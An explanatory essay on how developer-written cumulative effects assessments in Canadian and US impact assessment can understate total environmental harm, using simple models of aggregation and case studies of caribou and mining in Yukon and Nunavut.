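# Why a developer's own cumulative assessment tends to understate total harm

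## What is a cumulative effects assessment, and why does the developer write it?

An environmental impact assessment is a study of what a proposed mine, dam, road or similar project would probably do to its surroundings, done before the authorities decide whether to allow it. The practice began in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 and spread to other countries in the 1970s and 1980s. A cumulative effects assessment is the part of the study that covers the project together with everything else acting on the same place, such as older mines, farms and a dam that another company plans upstream. Nelson and Shirley (2022), in *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, searched the world's national laws and confirmed that 186 countries have an impact assessment law, which mentions cumulative effects in some form in 113 of them.

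In Canada, the company that wants to build a project also writes most of this analysis. Critics argue that the analysis understates the harm as a result. Following one project through the system helps explain their argument.

### One mine, from proposal to decision

Suppose a company wants to open a copper mine in a fictional valley in northern Canada. Two older mines already operate there, loggers have cut roads through the forest, and a caribou herd spends the winter on the slopes. The procedure described here comes from the Government of Canada's *Impact Assessment Act* (2019), as it stood in June 2026. The Act may soon change, because the Parliament of Canada's *Building Canada Strong Act*, a bill that would amend it, passed the House of Commons on 3 December 2026 and went on to the Senate (Meyer, 2026, *Carney’s Bill C-39 passes in House. What is it?*).

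The developer is the party that proposes a project or carries it out, called the "proponent" in official documents. It can be a company or a government body, since governments also build roads and dams.

Only around ten to twelve projects a year go through the full federal process, according to *IAA 101*, a public guide written by Canadian environmental law groups (Northrup, Kofahl and colleagues, 2025). If the mine is one of them, the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada first issues guidelines on what the company must study. The company then has three years to do or commission the studies and write them up as an impact statement. Northrup and colleagues write that project developers "hold the pen on the main analyses".

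The project then goes to reviewers, who are either the Agency's own staff or a panel, usually of three to five people, who must have no conflict of interest. Under the Government of Canada's Act, the Agency can order further studies if it finds the evidence too thin, and it can make the company do them. The reviewers also hear from the public, and they write their own report on the harmful effects they expect and how significant those are. The environment minister makes the final decision on whether the public interest justifies any significant harm that remains. For pipelines, nuclear projects and offshore energy, the federal cabinet decides instead.

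Legally, the Agency conducts the assessment and the company only supplies the statement, but that statement is the Agency's main evidence. A developer's "own" cumulative effects assessment means the cumulative part of the statement. Reviewers may catch an error in it, or they may lack the data to notice.

The statement deals with one valued component at a time. Valued components are the things people want the assessment to protect. In *Identifying Important Valued Components*, the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada invites residents to name whatever matters to them in the environment, health, society or the economy. The caribou herd would be one, and the river's trout might be another. For each component, the company needs a baseline, the state from which it measures change. Today's herd is the obvious choice, although two mines and decades of logging have presumably thinned it already.

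Mitigation is whatever the company does to prevent or reduce the harm. It could route the haul road around the winter range, or restore an old logging road elsewhere to make up for the new one. The harm that remains is the residual effect. A residual effect is significant if it is judged serious enough to weigh in the decision on approval, given factors such as its size, extent, duration and reversibility.

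The order of these steps matters. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's *Assessing Cumulative Environmental Effects under the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act, 2012* (2018) describes the usual practice. The company examines its project in isolation, applies mitigation, and only then looks at other activities, generally for those valued components that still have a residual effect. Its successor, the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada, keeps the same overall approach in its *Policy Framework for Assessing Cumulative Effects under the Impact Assessment Act* (2023). For the herd, the company would draw a boundary in space and time, list the other activities inside it, predict the combined effect, look for more mitigation, judge significance and plan follow-up monitoring.

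The trout, by contrast, may never enter the cumulative analysis if the company concludes that its water treatment will leave no residual effect on them, no matter how much the river has already been damaged. The Framework allows exceptions to this when the mitigation is uncertain or when the public or Indigenous communities are particularly worried about cumulative effects.

### What the law asks for

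The best-known legal definition comes from the US Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which advises the president. CEQ put it into regulations in 1978 and repeated it in *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis* (1997), part of a handbook for federal agencies. It defines a cumulative impact as the result of adding an action's "incremental impact" to past and present actions and to any future ones that are "reasonably foreseeable", whoever undertakes them. CEQ rescinded the regulations in a final rule in January 2026.

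In Canada, the long list of factors that an assessment must take into account includes the cumulative effects a project will probably have together with other physical activities, past or future.

Either sentence could mean that the assessment must cover how the herd will fare given everything that is happening to it, or only what the mine adds, with the rest as context. The Council took the broader view in its handbook, where cumulative effects are the total effect on a resource of all actions, no matter who took them. The Canadian wording ties the effects more closely to the project, which arguably makes the narrower reading easier to defend.

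The requirement to assess cumulative effects was supposed to change what goes into the study. Nelson and Shirley explain that in an ordinary impact assessment, the effects of other people's activities can be lost in the description of existing conditions. A cumulative assessment has to separate those effects and identify who is causing each one. It should also identify effects that are minor individually but serious in combination.

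Those minor effects were the reason for the requirement. Witnesses who testified to Congress in favour of the 1969 Act complained that important decisions about the environment were happening "in small but steady increments". Interim guidelines in 1970 warned that the effects of federal decisions could be "individually limited but cumulatively considerable". The Council's handbook gives the example of San Francisco Bay, where the decisions of more than 400 federal, state and local agencies may affect a single mile of the delta. Even if each agency does its job reasonably well, the estuary can end up in poor condition. The ecologist William Odum called this "the tyranny of small decisions" in 1982.

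### How the job fell to the applicant

None of this explains why a mining company should be the one to write about the two mines next door. Kennett's *Towards a New Paradigm for Cumulative Effects Management* (1999), a study of Canadian law and institutions, is the account to read on this question.

Impact assessment in Canada gained legal force while other ways of managing land weakened. It began as non-binding cabinet directives in the 1970s and became a formal order in 1984, which courts ruled mandatory in the Rafferty-Alameda and Oldman cases. In 1995, a statute with an explicit clause on cumulative effects replaced the order. Meanwhile, Alberta and Ontario cut the budgets of their environment and natural resource departments, and Alberta let its system of regional resource planning decline. As a result, project review became the main instrument for dealing with cumulative effects, and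 in many cases the only place where the public could effectively raise them.

Before project reviews had to cover cumulative effects, the applicant already supplied the information and paid much of the cost. This is sensible for the direct effects of a single mine, because the company knows what it plans to dig and can still move a road or a waste pond while the plans are on paper. Even Northrup and colleagues, who think that developers hold a disproportionate share of the power, call the developer's role in designing out harm critical. When legislators added cumulative effects to the list of things a review must cover, the applicant became responsible for assessing those too. Nobody in Kennett's history seems to have chosen the applicant because it was the right author for a study of a whole valley.

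Kennett highlights three features of the resulting system, all within a legal framework that lawmakers designed to review applications one at a time.

An assessment starts only when somebody applies to build something, and the reviewers consider only whether to allow that project and on what conditions. If the cumulative analysis shows that an older, licensed plant causes most of the damage, the reviewers have no good response, because that plant is not under review.

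The developer also drives the assessment. Kennett cites Gordon Robillard's example of a housing developer who would have to analyse the loss of riverside habitat across the entire Fraser River Valley to put his own project in proportion. Few builders could afford that. The first developer in an empty region also pays for data that later arrivals, possibly competitors, get to use. Reviewers can't easily supply the missing data, since they usually have neither the time nor the money for their own baseline studies.

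It also operates with little policy or planning behind it. If no government has decided how many caribou the valley should keep, the company has no fixed line for judging its effect. Kennett gives the example of grizzly bears. Whether losing half a region's grizzly habitat is significant depends on how much people value grizzlies and how many live nearby, so biology alone is not enough to decide it.

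The developer may have to propose its own threshold for a significant effect. The developers of Terra Nova, an oil project off Newfoundland, counted an effect as significant if it reached 1% of a population or of the environment's carrying capacity, or if it involved valued or endangered species. In its 1997 report, the review panel called these definitions "blunt instruments" that failed to deal properly with cumulative impacts. The panel offered no criteria of its own and recommended a workshop.

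Kennett's paper is an old argument about institutions, and some things have changed since he wrote it. For instance, the present Act provides for regional assessments by government, and a project review must take any relevant one into account. The bigger limitation is that he shows why developers are badly placed to assess cumulative effects, but not whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate them. A company that knows little about its neighbours could guess too high as easily as too low, unless something pushes its guesses down.

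### Three ways to understate harm

The claim that project developers' cumulative effects assessments tend to understate harm needs testing. The most obvious possible cause is the developer's interest in approval. The choice of boundaries, an already degraded baseline, ignorance of other companies' plans and a lack of power over those companies might each have the same effect, even if nobody deliberately adjusts a figure. Companies that train AI models now assess the risk of their own models too, so it matters which of these causes is responsible.

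"Understate" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. In the caribou example, with some invented numbers, the herd had 1,000 animals before the first mine and has 400 today.

In one case, the company predicts that its mine will reduce the herd by 8 animals, and the mine reduces it by 30. This is an *understated contribution*, meaning that the company has underestimated its own project's effect. It is an ordinary prediction error, and in principle people can find it by counting the caribou later, although it takes some effort to separate the mine's effect from the effects of logging or a hard winter.

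Now suppose that 8 is correct, but the statement omits the combined past and future effects of all the activities on the herd. This is an *unstated aggregate*. Every sentence in the statement could be accurate, and the minister would still not learn that the herd is in trouble.

Some early American evidence of this kind of silence comes from a study by McCold and Holman, reported in the Council's handbook. They examined 89 environmental assessments, the short form of review, from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. The sample is small and more than thirty years old, and one would expect short reviews to contain the least analysis. But in a typical year at that time, federal agencies prepared about 45,000 short reviews and only 450 full statements.

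In the remaining case, the company does report the fall from 1,000 to 400 and predicts that the herd will keep shrinking. But it attributes nearly all of the decline to others and judges its own share, 8 animals, insignificant, and nobody has to do anything. This is an *unowned aggregate*. It still counts as understating harm even though the company reports the total, because approval depends on significance. If the company and the reviewers judge significance by the mine's share alone, the total affects the decision no more than if the company had left it out.

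Canadian guidance allows this outcome. When a remedy is beyond the company's control, the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada expects the company to identify who has the authority to act and to summarise any commitments those parties have made, though they may have made none.

Kennett describes a case that went further, based on Roger Creasey's 1998 thesis about oil and gas wells in Alberta. Regulators there approved thousands of well sites a year, each with its own clearing and often a new access road, while provincial rules exempted individual sites from impact assessment. Many agencies shared the decisions and made them one small step at a time, so "no individual agency or regulatory process is accountable for cumulative environmental effects". Nobody in that process was effectively considering the total effect either.

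## How can every project's effect be small when the total harm is large?

Alberta's well sites fit a pattern that the economist Alfred Kahn described in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966), the article that gave William Odum his phrase. Kahn's example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The trains were slow and uncomfortable but ran in any weather. Many people drove, flew or took the bus when they could, so the railway lost money and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of the same travellers. In a passage that Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reprints, Kahn imagines a hundred consumers who each choose a small option x. Their choices add up to a large decision X, equal to 100x, which they might have voted against if asked.

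Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applies the idea to nature. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland through hundreds of conversions of small tracts. Nobody planned the loss, and Odum thinks the public would probably have opposed it, though he cites no survey. He describes a similar pattern in the Florida Everglades, where people unintentionally dried out the national park by adding drainage canals, roads and retirement villages one at a time.

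Nobody in these stories had to predict the consequences of a small decision before making it. Impact assessment adds that step, but even accurate predictions don't always solve the problem. A few small calculations show why. They assume honest developers with correct figures, so they show only that the total harm can be missed without anyone being at fault, not how often that happens.

### Simple addition

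Suppose ten companies each predict, correctly, that their mine will cost the herd 8 caribou. The herd loses 80 animals, but that number appears nowhere unless somebody adds up ten predictions that the companies may have filed years apart. (Percentages are trickier, because each company may take its percentage of whatever herd the earlier ones left.)

Ashdown Forest in England has heathland that is vulnerable to nitrogen dioxide from traffic. Natural England, the official conservation body, advised that a local plan for new housing needed no detailed study of its effect on the forest if it added fewer than 1,000 cars a day to nearby roads. Wealden District Council calculated that its plan would add 950 vehicles a day to one stretch of the A26. It called the impact "neutral" and decided that it did not have to consider other plans in combination. Lewes District Council and the South Downs National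 Park Authority later found that their joint plan would add 190 vehicles a day to the A26. The two plans together would add 1,140, which is above the threshold, but these two authorities did not investigate further either.

In *Wealden v SSCLG* (2017), Mr Justice Jay of the High Court added the figures and got 1,140 vehicles. Natural England had argued that its limit was low enough to cover combinations, since many plans were unlikely to affect the same place at the same time. Jay called this "anecdotal and little more than an assertion". A single plan that added 1,050 vehicles would have needed a closer look, and splitting the traffic between two districts made no difference because "the cars are the same and the nitrogen dioxide is the same".

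Crossing the limit only triggers a fuller study, so the sum does not prove that the heath would have been harmed. Consultants in the case thought the effect of 190 vehicles would be imperceptible. But a planning inspector had already noted in 2012 that nitrogen near the centre of the forest was well above what the habitats could withstand, and that Wealden's 950 vehicles left very little room for traffic from anyone else.

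No one stated the total. The authorities compared each figure with the limit separately and then treated it as zero. *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis* describes a similar problem with short environmental reviews in the United States, which tend to underestimate cumulative effects because they focus on whether a project's effects are significant.

The missing sum can be much larger when there are more projects. Noble (2010), in *Cumulative Environmental Effects and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, describes 1,940 square kilometres of prairie and sand dunes in southwest Saskatchewan, with about 1,500 gas wells and more than 3,000 kilometres of roads and trails. Only five of the proposals went through a full environmental assessment. All five assessments concluded that the impacts were not significant, and none discussed cumulative effects. Noble does not examine whether the five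 were right about their own wells.

The same can happen within one project. In 2007, Saskatchewan's highways ministry got permission to widen about 110 kilometres of road without an assessment, on the grounds that proper mitigation would make significant effects unlikely. A researcher later counted more than 120 wetlands wholly or partly inside the construction zone, and another count found 458 within 500 metres of the road.

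### A threshold

Adding up the Ashdown figures was enough to show the total harm. But sometimes every company can correctly report an effect of zero even though the total harm is large, so adding up their effects misses the harm.

Duinker and Greig, in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006), imagine a stream where the fish suffer no detectable harm as long as 30% of the water remains. Suppose a mine wants to take 40% of the water and a mill wants 35%. The mine alone would leave 60% and the mill alone 65%, so neither would detectably harm the fish by itself. Together they would leave only 25%, which would devastate the fish.

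The mill's answer of zero is correct if nobody else uses the stream. But if the mine is already running, the mill cuts the flow from 60% to 25%, and its project contribution is the entire loss of fish. A mill owner who still reports zero has understated that contribution and left out the aggregate. If the two companies apply at the same time and neither counts the other, neither reports the aggregate, and it is hard to say which company's contribution the loss was.

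Canadian guidance usually lets a company drop a valued component before the cumulative analysis if the project alone would not significantly affect it, as the copper company might do with the trout. This makes it fairly natural to assess the mill as if the mine did not exist. Duinker and Greig use the stream to show that projects can have a significant effect together even when none does alone. They admit that the opposite reasoning is attractive, because a project with no significant effect of its own seems unable to have a significant cumulative one.

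Someone could still catch the problem by adding up the water instead of the harm, since 40 plus 35 is more than 70, but only if they knew that the threshold was 70. Duinker and Greig write that ecological thresholds are difficult and sometimes impossible to determine, and that without good evidence, developers may have to assume that there is no threshold or that harm rises in a straight line. They cite the north Atlantic cod fishery as a system whose change is hard to reverse. Some assessors set a threshold by consulting the people affected. That may work for social and cultural matters, but consultation can't establish how much water a fish needs.

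The stream example is hypothetical, and Duinker and Greig base their article on their own professional experience rather than a formal review of assessments. The example is a good argument against dropping components early, but it doesn't show how often two projects together cross a threshold like this one.

### Rising damage

Each addition can also do more harm than the one before, even without any sudden break. Noble calls this "amplifying" and lists it as one of four types of cumulative effect.

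In a simple model, damage equals the square of the total load, such as tonnes of a pollutant. Four companies each plan a project with a load of 1. If each company studies its project as though it were the only one, it finds damage of 1² = 1, and the four estimates add up to 4. The actual damage from all four projects is 4² = 16.

Now let the companies arrive one after another, each correctly counting those already there:

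| Project | Total load | Total damage | Damage this project adds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Third | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Fourth | 4 | 16 | 7 |

The additions sum to 16. Suppose the authorities call an effect significant when it reaches 8. None of the four projects adds that much, so the authorities can approve all of them even though the total damage reaches twice the limit. A fifth project would add 9 and be the first to count as significant. If the authorities had applied the same limit to the total, they would have stopped at the third project, which raises the damage from 4 to 9.

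A test on the damage each project adds gets weaker as projects get smaller, whether or not anyone is splitting them up to avoid it. With a load of one half each, sixteen projects can pass before one adds as much as 8, and by then the total damage is 64.

How the harm is missed depends on which calculation the companies make. A fourth company that ignores its neighbours reports a harm of 1 when it really adds 7, and the four reports together also fail to state the total of 16. A fourth company that counts its neighbours reports its own 7 correctly. But even if it also reports the total, no one takes responsibility for that total when the authorities judge only the 7.

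Another reasonable way to measure a contribution is to compare the world with all four projects to the same world without one of them. Removing any one project lowers the damage from 16 to 9, so each is responsible for 7. The four contributions sum to 28, so this time the companies have overstated the harm. Lando and Schweizer (2021) use the same squared formula in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, a paper on legal liability. In their example, two firms emit 15 and 25 units, for a total harm of 40² = 1,600. The harm would be 625 without the smaller emitter and 225 without the larger one, so the contributions are 975 and 1,375, which sum to 2,350. Lando and Schweizer prove that for two polluters whose damage rises in this way, the with-and-without contributions always sum to at least the total.

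### Redundancy

With-and-without contributions can also add up to far less than the total harm. Suppose a harm occurs once emissions reach two units, and three plants emit one unit each. If any one plant were removed, the other two would still cause all of the harm. Each plant's contribution is therefore zero, and the contributions sum to zero.

Lawyers have argued about this kind of case for a long time. Lando and Schweizer repeat an example from 1934 in which three people push a car over a cliff when two would have been enough. Each can truthfully say the car would have gone over anyway.

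This is the clearest case of a total harm that no single project accounts for. All three companies can report the full harm, and each can correctly add that refusing its plant would prevent none of it. An AI developer can make the same argument about a model when its rivals already offer similar ones. A minister who considers one plant at a time has no environmental reason to refuse any of them, because at least two must be refused to reduce the harm.

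Individual contributions can also sum to less than the total harm when their effects overlap only partly. In another of Lando and Schweizer's examples, either of two polluters alone would kill 70 fish, and together they kill 100. Removing either polluter would save only 30 fish, so the two contributions sum to 60, leaving 40 deaths attributed to neither.

Lando and Schweizer care about this because it affects whether polluters clean up. Each could prevent its pollution at a cost of 49, and each fish is worth 1. Cleaning up both would cost society 98, which is less than the 100 it loses in fish. But if a court makes each firm pay only for the 30 fish that its own restraint would have saved, neither will spend 49 to avoid a bill of 30 while the other keeps polluting. (If both start out clean, they have reason to stay clean, because the first to pollute would owe 70.) Charging each firm for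 an accurate measure of its own contribution can therefore help keep both polluting.

The two methods go wrong because each puts every project in a position that only one can hold. Studying every project in isolation treats each one as if it had arrived first, while comparing the world with and without each project treats each one as if it had arrived last.

| Example | Actual harm | Sum if all count as first | Sum if all count as last |
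|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten mines, 8 caribou each | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Mine and mill on the stream (1 = loss of the fish) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Four projects with rising damage | 16 | 4 | 28 |
| Two polluters with overlapping harm, in fish | 100 | 140 | 60 |
| Three plants, two of which suffice (1 = the harm) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So adding up the effects of separately assessed projects does not always understate the total harm. Where effects overlap, as with the two polluters, companies that study their projects in isolation report more harm in total than the projects cause together. The US handbook calls effects that combine to less than their sum "countervailing". Whether an assessment overstates or understates harm depends on how the effects combine and what the company compared its project with.

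Counting the projects in their real order always gives the right total, because each company measures its effect from the conditions the previous project left. But it can assign responsibility strangely. Of the three plants, the second to open gets all of the blame.

The Shapley value, which Lando and Schweizer favour for courts, divides the harm more fairly. It averages each party's contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have arrived. Each of the three plants is assigned a third of the harm, each of the two polluters is assigned 50 fish, and each of the four projects is assigned 4. The shares always sum to the total harm.

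This method is of limited use for deciding which projects to approve. Each share of 4 is below the significance limit of 8, so authorities who judge the shares separately will still approve all four projects. The method also requires an estimate of the harm from every possible combination of projects. Ten projects have 1,024 combinations, including the one with no projects, and few companies could study even a small fraction of them.

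### When the problem disappears

The small estimates for each project are safe to use if harm is proportional to load and somebody keeps a running total. When harm is proportional, a mine that reduces the herd by 8 caribou does so whether it opens first or tenth, and regardless of who else is in the valley. A company can then get the right answer by studying its own project in isolation. Whoever keeps the running total has to add that answer to the rest and compare the total, not just the latest addition, with the limit.

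Even if harm isn't proportional to load, a running total of the loads can still work, as long as someone knows how much harm each level of load causes. For the stream, this would require a record of all the water that companies are allowed to take and a decent estimate of how much the fish need.

The Ashdown ruling requires this kind of running total. Mid Sussex District Council understood it to mean that councils have to include the traffic from other plans before they apply the limit of 1,000 vehicles, and that the judge had not necessarily found the limit itself unlawful.

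Consultants in the case warned that if no effect was too small to matter, an authority could approve nothing until it had considered every scheme in the region together, down to a single car journey. Jay accepted part of this argument. If each plan added only 20 vehicles, it would take fifty plans to reach the limit, and planners might reasonably consider that many unlikely. That seems fair for housing plans around one forest, but it would have been a poor assumption in southwest Saskatchewan, with its 1,500 wells, or on the New England coast, where people converted hundreds of small tracts of marsh. How small an effect authorities can safely ignore depends on how many similar effects are coming, and a single applicant is unlikely to know that.

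The total was also unusually easy for the councils at Ashdown to keep, because both plans came with a traffic forecast for the same road. To total the effects on a caribou herd or a river system, somebody first has to decide how far out to look for other projects.

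## How does the choice of study area and time span shrink a project's effect?

The study area is the territory within which a company measures its project's effects and counts everyone else's activities. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency illustrates the choice with a caribou herd that ranges over 5,000 square kilometres. A new project in the south of the range would directly affect the herd within 3 kilometres of the site. In the north, other people are building roads and clearing seismic lines, the narrow strips that survey crews cut through forest. Noise from a proposed airport just outside the range would also keep caribou off some land inside it.

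If the site itself is small, the project affects a circle of about 28 square kilometres. That circle can cover all of the study area or almost none of it, depending on how large that area is. Of the four areas below, only the herd's range comes from the agency's example.

| Study area | Size (km²) | Share the project affects | Other activities that count |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 3 km around the site | 28 | 100% | None |
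| 10 km around the site | 314 | 9% | None |
| The herd's range | 5,000 | 0.6% | Roads, seismic lines, airport noise |
| A region ten times larger | 50,000 | 0.06% | All of these, and many that never touch the herd |

The caribou lose the same land in every row. But if the company treats anything under 1% as insignificant, much as the developers of the Terra Nova oil project did, the effect counts as significant in the first two rows and insignificant in the last two.

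The agency warns that a study area can be too large or too small. In a very large area, the project can look like "a small drop in a large bucket", and the company tends to report the total effect but dismiss its own share. In a very small area, the project can look like "a large drop in a small bucket", which could hurt the company's case for approval. But a small area also leaves out the roads, the seismic lines and the airport, so the company has no combined effect to report.

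A company can get both advantages by dividing its own effect by the large area and listing only the activities in the small one.

The percentage can also be the project's share of the damage rather than of the land. João (2007), in *A research agenda for data and scale issues in Strategic Environmental Assessment*, a paper mainly about assessing whole plans and programmes, quotes a 1998 remark by William Ross about Canadian cases. Ross wrote that a larger study area makes the project's percentage of the damage smaller, because the study captures more of the other sources. He added that he would not suggest companies do this on purpose. João calls doing it on purpose "scale abuse", and she knew of little documented evidence for it. One of her few examples, in which corrupt firms in Brazil used maps of poor detail to win work and escape penalties, concerns the detail of the maps rather than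 the size of the study area.

A developer may also choose a bad boundary for innocent reasons, such as cost. According to a 1996 guide that João quotes, companies may find large study areas onerous, and a large area may permit only a superficial study. A company that wants approval therefore has reason to measure its harm as a share of a large area, but it can save money by counting few neighbouring projects, and both choices make the harm look smaller.

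In *Data and Scale Issues for SEA*, João (2005) summarises her 2002 empirical study, which examined level of detail and size of area separately. Changes in scale altered the results, including which effects counted as significant. This can matter early in an assessment, because assessors drop effects that look insignificant before anyone studies them closely.

Therivel and Ross (2007), in *Cumulative effects assessment*, reviewed assessments of projects in Canada and of plans in the United Kingdom, and concluded that both handled scale poorly. Assessors often had no clear method for deciding what to include and gave too little attention to other past and likely future activities. Therivel and Ross relied on the literature and on cases they knew, so their review is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

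### Short horizons and missing seasons

The choice of time span has a similar effect. In another of the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's examples, an Indigenous community eats fish that may still contain mercury from a pulp mill, which polluted the river for 50 years and closed 25 years ago. A new hydroelectric reservoir will flood land and release more mercury, and levels will take about 30 years to become safe again. The study should therefore cover the past 75 years and the next 30.

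Suppose the dam company instead looked ten years back and ten years ahead. The study would leave out the mill, which closed before the period began, and the last twenty years of contamination from the reservoir. Some effects also take a long time to show. A change in a wildlife population may take several generations to become fully apparent, and in a short study that delay would look like an absence of harm.

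Caribou herds use different ground at different times of year, so a company that surveys a slope in autumn can truthfully report few caribou on land where they give birth in spring.

### Ninety-two assessments in the Yukon

*Mining, Caribou, and Impact Assessment in Unceded Kaska Dena Territory, Yukon* (Cameron and Doyle, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence of how these choices work in practice. The Kaska Dena are an Indigenous people whose territory covers about a quarter of Yukon, in northwestern Canada. Eleven woodland caribou herds live there, and mining has been the main industrial use of the land for decades.

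Cameron and Doyle searched the public registry of the Yukon Environmental and Socio-economic Assessment Board, the independent body that wrote the assessments, for hard-rock mining and exploration projects between 2006 and 2024. They found 135 and read the proposals, comments, reports and decisions. They then removed projects whose assessment did not treat wildlife as a valued component and projects without a finished report, where the review was still under way or the company had withdrawn. That left 92 assessments, 90 for exploration projects and two for full mines.

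For each project, they recorded whether the board thought it overlapped with caribou, whether the board considered the effects significant, whether it thought mitigation could deal with them, what it recommended, and what the government decided. The Ross River Dena Council, Liard First Nation and the Liard Aboriginal Women's Society, all Kaska organisations, reviewed the findings. They know the land well, but the first two strongly oppose one of the mines in the sample, so their review is not neutral.

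Fyre Lake, an exploration property in the range of the Finlayson caribou herd, is the clearest case of a misleading map. In 2014, the board minimised the project's effect by calculating that the site covered only 0.002% of a "wildlife key area", a mapped zone where surveyors had recorded caribou at certain times of year. A map showed the tiny site inside this large zone. Because the zone was so big, the board concluded that the project's remaining effects would not interact with those of activities outside its mineral claims.

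There was already a mine operating in that zone, along with several active exploration projects, and the map showed none of them. It also left out neighbouring mineral claims, old claims, and roads and trails. Cameron and Doyle redrew it with the Yukon government's own public data, and the supposedly vast undisturbed habitat was no longer there. (They date two of their data layers to 2019 and 2022, so some of what the new map shows may be more recent than the assessment.)

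This example combines a large study area with a short list of neighbouring projects. The percentage alone would hardly have justified rejecting any project, since 500 projects of the same size would together cover just 1% of the zone. It also understated the harm, because caribou avoid noise and dust for up to several kilometres beyond a site. If a round site of 1 square kilometre keeps caribou 3 kilometres away on all sides, they lose about 40 square kilometres of habitat.

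The board excluded 19 of the 90 exploration projects from the caribou analysis entirely. It concluded that they did not overlap with caribou habitat, so it expected them to have no effects on caribou. Cameron and Doyle compared the sites with the range maps available at the time and found that at least 13 of the 19, and possibly 17, were inside a herd's range.

One cause was that the board relied on key areas instead of whole herd ranges. Four of the eleven herds had no key areas on the map for lack of surveys. The inventory also deliberately excluded the places where caribou calve and raise newborns, on the grounds that this habitat was too extensive to map. At the Bolt property, the board assessed work from June to October on land that the Finlayson herd used for calving and migration. The Ross River Dena Council pointed out the overlap, but the company still only had to route its flights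 around the mapped autumn mating area.

The board drew these boundaries, but mining companies made similar choices in their own studies for the two full mines. BMC Minerals left calving out of its baseline studies for the Kudz Ze Kayah mine. It argued that mountain caribou scatter so widely to calve that they were unlikely to encounter the project, and that it had no meaningful way to assess where they went. It then rated every effect on the herd as low, including the indirect loss of calving habitat. The board, the federal environment department and both Kaska nations found this inaccurate and misleading.

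North American Tungsten argued that the Mactung mine posed a low risk to caribou partly because the region had other suitable habitat. The board's executive committee disagreed, concluding that caribou could not use any of the mine site for calving during the mine's 16 years, and perhaps longer.

So reviewers caught the problem in both of the companies' own studies. Small percentages also didn't usually lead the board to call effects insignificant. Where it recognised an overlap with caribou, it found significant effects in 69 of 71 exploration projects, then generally accepted mitigation as the way to address them. In this sample, the boundaries distorted assessments most where they excluded the caribou or the neighbouring projects.

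### One project in several pieces

A company can also make a project's effect look smaller through project splitting, which means seeking approval for parts of one development separately so that no assessment covers the whole. The study area for each part may still be reasonable.

Cameron and Doyle counted an assessment as split if the company sought separate approvals for elements that were close together in space or time, such as a drilling site and its access road, or used amendments to expand a project's area or duration significantly. They found splitting in 40 of the 92 assessments (43%), at 13 of the 45 properties. Twenty-six properties had only one assessment, which could not count as split under this definition. Excluding those assessments raises the rate to about 61% (40 of 66).

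The Keg property grew the most. In 2010, the government approved exploration on 53 mineral claims covering 11 square kilometres, after the board had wrongly found no overlap with caribou. The company immediately applied to add 2,963 claims covering another 589 square kilometres, and the government approved them. This expanded the area open to exploration to 600 square kilometres, about 55 times the area in the first assessment. A claim is a right to explore, so the company did not necessarily disturb all of that land.

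The roads at 3 Aces grew in stages. The first approval, in 2011, allowed 5 kilometres of new road. The board considered the effects on caribou significant but manageable, because the company promised to hide the entrance behind logs and brush, keep the roads narrow, restore the land afterwards and ban its workers from hunting. In 2015, the company got permission for 15 kilometres of road across the river from a public road. The board thought these roads would attract few outsiders because they were "partially hidden from view".

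The company then applied to build a temporary bridge over the river to connect the hidden roads to the Yukon highway system. The board found that mitigation could deal with the extra access. Another 30 kilometres of road followed the bridge, reaching 10 kilometres further north. Each step could build on the previous one, and nobody assessed the roads and the bridge together.

At Kudz Ze Kayah, the company extended the project's time span after the first approval. Its 2015 exploration permit allowed work from May to October for five years. The access road crossed the herd's winter range, but since no work would take place in winter, the board left winter effects out of its assessment. It also cited the seasonal schedule as one reason the disturbance would be acceptable. Within two years, amendments allowed year-round work for ten years, which raised the permitted working time from 30 months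 to 120.

BMC Minerals was also applying to explore the nearby Kona, Pelly and GP4F sites at about the same time, and the board assessed each one separately.

None of this proves that the companies planned it. A company that finds promising rock while exploring will naturally want more land, better roads and a longer season. Cameron and Doyle accept that companies may reasonably work in phases, but they object that the board did not assess the phases as a whole, even when it could expect more activity or knew that more was already under way. Their 43% therefore measures how often companies submitted phases separately, whether they had hidden their plans or not yet made them.

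The law let the board combine separate applications into one project and assess activities it thought likely to follow, even if the company had not mentioned them. The board could probably have used the second power to assess a road to a remote drilling site, since such a site often isn't workable without one.

A review board can sometimes see the harm even when it reviews a project in pieces. At Macmillan Pass, a company won approval for an exploration site in 2011 and applied seven months later to upgrade the road to it. The board saw that the road was the greater threat to caribou and recommended against the upgrade, but the government approved it. Cameron and Doyle argue that refusal generally gets harder at later stages, because by then the company has spent heavily on the site and the reviews.

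A short time horizon also makes a project's effect look smaller. The board often assumed that exploration would end after five or ten years and that the company would then restore the land. But a company that hopes to open a mine has no reason to tear up roads it still needs. Of eleven applications to renew exploration programmes, the government approved ten without confirmation that the companies had done the restoration their first permits required, and the company behind the eleventh withdrew. Habitat loss that the board had treated as temporary could continue for decades without any assessment counting it as permanent.

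### The same pattern in Nunavut

The Yukon board treats cumulative effects only as background, which might explain some of these omissions. Nunavut and several other Canadian jurisdictions require project assessments to cover cumulative effects. Cameron and Kennedy (2023), in *Can Environmental Assessment Protect Caribou?*, studied every mine proposal that went through a full review by the Nunavut Impact Review Board from 1999 to 2019. Reviewers initially rejected some of the proposals, but every assessment eventually concluded that the effects on caribou were not significant, despite evidence to the contrary. Cameron and Kennedy identify three ways in which serious effects came to look insignificant: the "strategic use of scale", mitigation, and the selective use of Inuit knowledge and consultation.

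This suggests that a legal duty to assess cumulative effects doesn't prevent the problem, but the two studies share a lead researcher, so they are not fully independent. The word "strategic" also implies a purpose, which is harder to establish than the result.

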